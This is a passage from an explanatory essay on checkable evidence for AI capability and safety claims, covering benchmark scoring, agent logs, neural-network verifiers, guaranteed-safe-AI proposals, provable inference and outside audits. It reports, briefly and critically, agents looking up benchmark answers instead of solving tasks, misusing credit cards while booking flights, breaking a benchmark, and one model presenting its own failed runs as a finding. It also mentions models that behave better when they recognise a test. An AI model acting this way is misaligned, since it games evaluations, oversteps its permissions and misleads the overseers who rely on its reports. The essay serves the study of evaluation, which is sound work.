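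Here is an example with 100 questions. The model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on 50 of them, a 60 per cent chance on 30 and a 20 per cent chance on the remaining 20. It knows these chances and answers only when it expects to gain:

| Penalty c | Answers if its chance is above | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score | Score if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
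| 1 | 50% | 80 | 63 | 17 | 46 | 34 |
| 4 | 80% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 25 | −65 |

The model's knowledge is the same in each row, but the share of its answers that are wrong falls from 33 per cent to 10 per cent. The penalty can also change which model wins. A rival that gives 60 right answers and leaves 40 questions blank would lose 67 to 60 without a penalty, but win 60 to 46 with a penalty of 1.

A model with poorly calibrated confidence scores worse under this rule. If its confidence is 90 per cent on questions it gets right only 60 per cent of the time, it loses an average of 1 point on each of them when the penalty is 4. Users would want a test to expose this fault.

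First Proof (2026) introduced negative scoring in its October round to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. One entrant, built on the openly available model Kimi K3, made major errors in every solution it submitted, so it would probably have scored higher by submitting nothing. The other systems also changed between rounds, so the results do not show how much the penalty affected their behaviour.

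Penalising wrong answers takes little extra work, but organisers have to announce the penalty in advance and let the model decline to answer. Allowing it to decline is simple for a question with one answer. For a project that takes an agent several hours, organisers could let the agent report failure and penalise it only if it presents faulty work as finished. The main obstacle is that developers advertise the percentage of tasks solved, and a penalty would replace that figure with a lower one that is harder to explain.

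### Reading the logs

Publishing solvers' source code and proofs lets outsiders repeat a contest's checks. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is its log, a record of what it read, wrote and did. Kapoor and Stroebl published all their logs and used a language model to search them for suspicious behaviour. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, instead of solving the task. Others had misused credit cards while booking flights. A grader that checks only the final answer or booking can miss both problems.

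The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of words), or about 115,000 per run. One person reading full-time at ordinary speed would need about 60 years to finish them. Using an AI to read them makes the audit possible, but it may overlook things, so there may be more to find than it reports.

Later tests have produced similar surprises. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's benchmarks, which is based on a board game.

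Logs are weaker evidence than a proof. They can show that an agent copied an answer, but a log with no sign of copying doesn't show that the answer is right or that the model had never seen the task in training. Many developers of closed models also show only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Publishing logs conflicts with keeping problems hidden, because a log normally contains the task and often the solution. First Proof avoids the conflict by retiring its problems after each round, so it can publish everything, including the solutions, referees' reports, costs and system logs. If a benchmark reuses its tasks for years, its organizers would have to show the logs only to auditors, or publish them for a small sample of tasks and then replace those tasks.

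### Correcting results later

CASC can revise its ranking after the contest, and the SAT Competition marks disqualified solvers. On Chatbot Arena, models have disappeared with much less explanation. Singh and colleagues found that the site had effectively stopped showing users 205 of 243 public models without telling the developers. The official list of retired models had 47 names.

Epoch AI has started to audit benchmarks. Stewart announced its Benchmark Reviews on 8 October 2026. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart reported four new reviews, which rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". For four other benchmarks, Epoch AI lacked the information to decide. Another organisation should review Epoch AI's own benchmarks, because they compete for attention with those Epoch AI reviews.

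Readers can learn from these reviews that a test is bad, but the reviews do not correct the scores that developers have already advertised. Correcting them may require an auditor to run the old model again. Armin Biere could run SAT solvers from 2016 on problems from 2022 because their code was public. When a company retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer repeat its tests. If the logs were saved, someone can still regrade the old answers after finding an error in the answer key.

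### What easily graded tests leave out

Strict rules favour tasks with clear answers, but much valuable work has none. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give this as one reason why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy. Brand and Burnham similarly object that tests of office and freelance work, though realistic in some ways, provide complete instructions at the start, whereas workers usually have to ask questions, deal with half-finished files and respond to feedback. The Remote Labor Index is also limited to projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening.

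Combining many benchmarks into an index doesn't solve this if they all leave out the same kinds of work. An index can also hide differences that the benchmarks do measure. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

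Epoch AI therefore took the opposite approach and graded AI systems by hand on its own staff's work. Its earlier *How close is AI to taking my job?* counted a task as done only if its author would use the result, and the AI systems failed every task. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and the planning of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, one attempt and no help. People graded the results against a list of requirements for human work.

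Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but no model could reliably do work that Epoch AI would accept. An answer key would have trouble catching the kind of mistakes they made. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

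*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, but in the hand-graded test GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, so a simple count of acceptable work would have scored all six at zero and hidden the gap between the two leaders.

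The result is a good reason to doubt that equal index scores mean equal usefulness, but it is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general. With 11 equally weighted tasks, each one can change the average by up to 9 points, so two tasks could produce most of a 17-point gap. The tasks also come from one organisation, which has its own idea of a good chart or a well-planned experiment.

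More tasks would help, but RAND, the research institute, describes the cost and slowness of expert grading as a constraint on testing language models. It also describes bias and poor agreement with experts as weaknesses of AI graders. Hong found one such bias when the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

The Remote Labor Index shows that human judges can cover a larger set. They compare each AI result with a paid professional's work and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best automation rate rose from 2.5 per cent at the test's release to 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the models account for only part of the increase. To separate the two effects, the organisers could run an older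 model in the new harness, as CASC enters the previous year's winners alongside the new provers.

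## Can a claim that an AI system is safe be given a checkable certificate?

One recorded success in a capability test shows that an AI model can write a working computer virus, just as one satisfying assignment shows that a formula is satisfiable. But safety claims are often about what a system will never do. The claim that a model will never write a working virus covers every possible input, just as the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable covers every possible assignment.

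### One example or every input

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can try them all. SAT solvers use deduction to avoid trying every assignment, and in principle the same could work for a model. A trained neural network is a fixed list of arithmetic operations, so someone could write the question "Does any prompt produce a forbidden output?" as an enormous formula. A satisfying assignment would describe such a prompt, and a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable would certify that none exists.

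Besides the size of the formula, another obstacle is that "forbidden" must be defined exactly enough to be written as a formula. "The output never contains sixteen digits in a row" is exact enough. Guaranteeing it doesn't even require studying the model, because a short program can block such outputs, and someone can prove that program correct. The model and the program then divide the work the way an untrusted solver and a verified checker do.

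The claim "the model never helps anyone commit fraud" has no exact definition, so it cannot be formally proved. A letter asking a customer to confirm their bank details may be fraud or ordinary business, depending on who sends it and why, and no program can determine which from the text alone.

### What a clean test record shows

Without a proof, developers rely on testing. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

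p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

After 10,000 clean trials, a model with a million conversations a day could still fail about 300 times a day. Even this bound depends on several conditions:

- **The trials must be independent.** If the 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 scenarios, and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, there are really only 100 trials. The bound is then 3 per cent.
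- **The grader must notice failures.** If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.06 per cent.
- **The test inputs must resemble real ones.** An attacker looks for the rare prompt that works, so the failure rate on random prompts says little about how often attacks succeed.
- **The model must behave the same way outside the test.** A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could pass any number of trials.

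### Proofs about small neural networks

Programs called neural network verifiers can go further than testing when the network is small and the property is exact. They prove claims about every input in a region, even if the region contains infinitely many points. Here is a tiny network whose input x is between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 1.6. Both h₁ and h₂ are at most 1, which shows only that y is at most 2. A verifier can get a better bound by splitting the range of x in half. If x is at most 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1. If x is at least 0.5, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5. In both halves y is at most 1.5, so the claim holds for every x. On larger networks, the number of pieces can double with each round of splitting.

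These verifiers have had their own annual contest, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. One set of problems uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

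A tool can answer that the property holds or that some input violates it. If it reports a violation, it must supply the input, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. Rounding complicates this check. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, so an input very close to the limit may violate the property in one program and satisfy it in another. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove that a property held while another reported a violation, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample that was valid only with the tolerance still earned full points, but the organisers no longer used it to penalise a tool that had answered "holds".

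An answer of "holds" earns the same ten points as "violated" and requires no proof. A wrong answer loses 150 points. If p is the probability that an answer is wrong, the average score is 10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p, so answering raises the average score only if p is below 1/16, close to SV-COMP's threshold of 1/17. But the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

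| Tool | Place | Score | "Violated" answers credited | "Holds" answers credited | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |

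A credited "holds" may not be backed by a proof. SobolBox, for example, runs the network on many sample inputs and searches near the most extreme results. If it finds no violation, it can answer "holds". Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because a violation could lie between the samples. The contest credited 204 of them on the same terms as proofs.

Two problem sets are meant to expose such errors. SoundnessBench includes networks with planted counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. Another set translates 100 random SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into small networks, so the correct verdicts are known. SobolBox did not enter SoundnessBench, and on the SAT-based set it used a search mode that never answers "holds". Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future contests. This suggests that in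 2026 a tool that wrongly answered "holds" for a network with a planted counterexample was penalized only if another tool found the counterexample.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it came within 3 per cent of the winner's score. If AI makes it this easy to write a competitive verifier, there will soon be many more, and users will have more reason to ask for proofs that a separate program can check.

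### How much the proofs cover

The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The maximum was the same in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, even though the main track grew from 16 problem sets to 24 between the two contests. Large open-weight language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

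The figure of 138 million parameters overstates what verification tools can handle, because some problems for that network let only a single pixel of an image change. One problem set covers vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its two networks have only about 70,000 parameters each and two or three layers, and their developers made them this small because transformers are so hard to verify.

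The properties are also narrow. For example, for one network that classifies small photographs, a verifier tried to prove for each of 10,000 test photographs that the network would give the right label even if each pixel's brightness changed by any amount up to 2/255. The network labelled 83.5 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the verifier proved the property for 66.0 per cent. It reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on another 6.6 per cent. Each proof covers only one photograph and its near-copies, not new photographs.

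The set closest to chatbot safety shows the same limitation with language. One of its networks, with about 4,000 parameters, has to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all their number lists, and asked the verifiers to prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly. A proof certifies the network only for wordings that fall inside the box, and users can't tell whether their own wording does.

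### Proofs from verifiers and from explanations

A verifier can output a proof, much as a SAT solver does. For the tiny network with the limit of 1.6, the proof would list the split at 0.5 and the bounds on h₁, h₂ and y in each half. A checker would only have to repeat the arithmetic and confirm that the halves cover the whole range.

In 2022, Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and colleagues built this kind of proof output into the verifier Marabou. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* reports their tests on the aircraft networks, where proof production succeeded in almost all cases and added little to the running time. VNN-COMP's organisers call compulsory proofs for "holds" answers a longer-term goal, so in this respect the contest is roughly where the SAT Competition was before 2013.

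Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues took a different approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which draws on the study of how a network's internal parts produce its answers. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. With four numbers from 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists, and each extra number multiplies the number of lists by 64.

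A shorter proof has to use an explanation of how the model works. If the proof shows that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, it can handle large groups of lists together. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and that more accurate explanations gave better bounds.

The main difficulty is the part of the model that no explanation covers. Suppose ten small unexplained effects each change the result by up to 0.1 in either direction. In practice they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.3, but a proof must allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 1.0. A larger model has far more of these effects, and they can build up from layer to layer until the guaranteed accuracy is no better than guessing.

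Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later studied a slightly harder task, in which networks learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Such proofs are a useful test of an explanation of how a network works, but these tasks have an exact right answer for every input, unlike most safety questions.

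### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed building AI systems so that proofs about them are possible. Their approach needs three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
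- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model

For example, an AI system might control the drain of a water tank. In the world model, at most 5 units of water flow in per minute, and the open drain removes 6. The specification requires that the level never exceed 100. The AI controls the drain freely below 90, but a simple program checks the level every minute and keeps the drain open for the next minute whenever the level is 90 or higher.

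If the water level starts below 95, it stays below 95 at every check. A level below 90 can rise by at most 5 before the next check, and a level of 90 or more falls because the drain removes water faster than it arrives. The level therefore never reaches 100. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it would also hold for a much larger AI.

If a storm brings 12 units in a minute, a tank at 89 rises to 101 before the next check. The world model was wrong, even though the proof contains no mistake and every verified checker would still accept it.

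Critics mainly object that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only through a model of it, as Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). People have good models of water tanks, but no comparable model of what a new DNA sequence would do in a human body or how a million readers would react to a message. Even a good model needs accurate measurements to start from. Someone who receives a proof about a machine also has to inspect the machine to know that it is the one in the proof.

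VNN-COMP already has small versions of this problem. In one set of tasks, the goal is to prove that a small network keeps a flying drone stable. The tasks replace the drone's real equations of motion with a second small network, which researchers trained to imitate them in two dimensions. A proof therefore applies to the imitation, and someone would still have to show that the imitation is close enough to the drone.

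Writing the specification is a separate difficulty, because "harm" is harder to define than an overflowing tank. If the definition leaves out some kind of harm, the verifier could certify a system that causes it. Similarly, a SAT solver would solve the wrong problem if a programmer encoded the party problem with groups of three guests instead of four.

Supporters have answers to much of this. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, responded to the critics in early 2025. The guarantee was always relative to a world model, and the model doesn't have to predict everything. Its builders can deliberately overstate the danger, for example by allowing for an inflow of 20 units when the record is 12. They can also include uncertainty, so that the proof bounds the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Sensors can monitor the real inflow and trigger a shutdown if it gets close to the assumed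 limit. Engineers of bridges and aircraft also work with imperfect models, and their calculations still prevent many failures.

These replies are convincing for systems with a limited job, such as controlling a tank or balancing a power grid. They are much weaker for a general assistant that talks to anyone about anything, because its effects depend mostly on what people do with its answers. A world model conservative enough to cover every user would probably rule out nearly all useful answers.

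Better AI will help with only part of the problem. AI systems can already write long proofs and competitive verifiers, so the work of proving may soon stop being an obstacle. They could also draft world models and specifications, but people would have to read these and decide whether the models match reality and the specifications match what people want. That may be possible for a page of definitions, but it would be much harder for a model of a city.

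### Certifying the test instead of the model

A developer may be able to certify the narrower claim that a specific model produced specific answers on a specific test. This claim is exact even when the test's subject is vague. Outside testers normally have to trust the developer about which model answers their questions, and a certificate would let them check.

One method uses secure hardware. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program and model it loads, runs the test, and signs the fingerprint together with the results. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that tested versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 this way. The developer and the tester do not have to show each other the model or the test questions.

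The trusted base then includes the chip and its manufacturer. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer would have if it ran the test in its own data centre.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence on hardware. They let a developer prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, a value that hides the model but cannot later be matched to a different one. The developer can then prove that an answer came from the committed model.

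Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that does this for language models. Users could check that a company had not secretly switched them to a cheaper model, and Anthropic suggests such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The method is still expensive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Kapoor and Stroebl's large comparison of AI agents cost about $40,000, so if costs rose in proportion, proving every answer would cost roughly $3 million to $4 million.

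Spot checks could reduce the number of proofs needed. The developer would commit to all its answers, and the tester would then choose 300 at random and ask for proofs. If the developer had faked 1 per cent of the answers, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

Researchers have applied the same idea to proofs of unsatisfiability. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) improves ZKUNSAT, a protocol that lets someone prove that a formula has no solution without revealing the proof. A company might want to hide the proof because it can reveal how the company's solver searches or how its product works. The protocol turns each clause into a polynomial, commits to it, and checks every resolution step on the hidden clauses.

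ZKUNSAT handled only 220 of 510 proofs for problems from the 2002 SAT contest within its 32 GB of memory. It needed so much memory because it split the derivation of every learned clause into single resolution steps and stored each intermediate result. Keeping the derivations whole saves memory but reveals their lengths. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore gave every derivation the same length, for example 16 steps, by padding short ones and dividing long ones. This let them certify about 62 per cent more problems.

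The method keeps the proof secret, but both sides see the formula. If the formula described a company's neural network, it would reveal the network's parameters. Keeping them secret would therefore require a protocol that also hides the formula.

A certified test result leaves several important questions open:

- **The test may be poor.** A proof that a model passed 10,000 weak questions only proves that it passed 10,000 weak questions.
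- **The developer may have trained the model on the questions.** The commitment fixes the model but does not show how it came about.
- **The developer may have run the test many times.** It could certify only the best result, as companies did with private variants on Chatbot Arena.
- **Customers may get a different model.** To rule this out, the developer would have to keep proving its answers after the test.
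- **The surrounding software may differ.** A model that refuses a request in the test may comply when it has other instructions or tools.

### Evidence that only an auditor can see

Much of the evidence about an AI system's safety comes from sources such as internal experiments, records of how employees use the models, and training plans, rather than from proofs or test scores. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all of this evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions. In October 2026, it announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's.

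METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct problems. According to a summary on the website Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

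METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One measure, based on an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, but other analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing.

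Publishing everything would still not have turned the assessment into a certificate. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Two competent auditors could reach different estimates from the same documents, whereas correct LRAT checkers always agree on whether a given proof is valid.

Outside review can still produce unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not examined whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

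METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's next report, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The terms of a review affect how much weight it deserves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which is reassuring about this review. But if a company can veto publication, readers may see only the reviews it is willing to release, just as they may see only a developer's best test scores.

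*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by the Jerusalem Post in December 2026, reports on a meeting between US officials and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company promised to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by the same date.

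The accord behind these dates is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The commitments Reuters describes also do not specify what an auditor must be allowed to see, what it may publish, or what happens if it finds a problem. A company could meet the deadline either by hiring a firm that reads its reports or by giving a team the kind of access METR had.

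An auditor's judgement has something in common with that of CASC's panel, the three researchers who decide whether a prover's output is an acceptable proof. Both rely on expertise where no program can settle the question. But the panel works under much easier conditions:

| | CASC's panel | A company's safety auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the judges | The contest | The company |
| Question | Is this proof acceptable? | Are the risks from this model low enough? |
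| Evidence | A printed proof with a source for every line | Internal data, interviews and documents |
| Help from software | GDV checks the structure and can test each step | Programs can check individual results, but not the whole argument |
| How others can find a mistake | Check the same proof again | Obtain the same access |

A mistake can also be more serious in a safety audit. If CASC's panel accepts a bad proof, a prover gets one point too many, but an auditor who accepts a bad safety argument may be the last outsider to examine the model before the public uses it.
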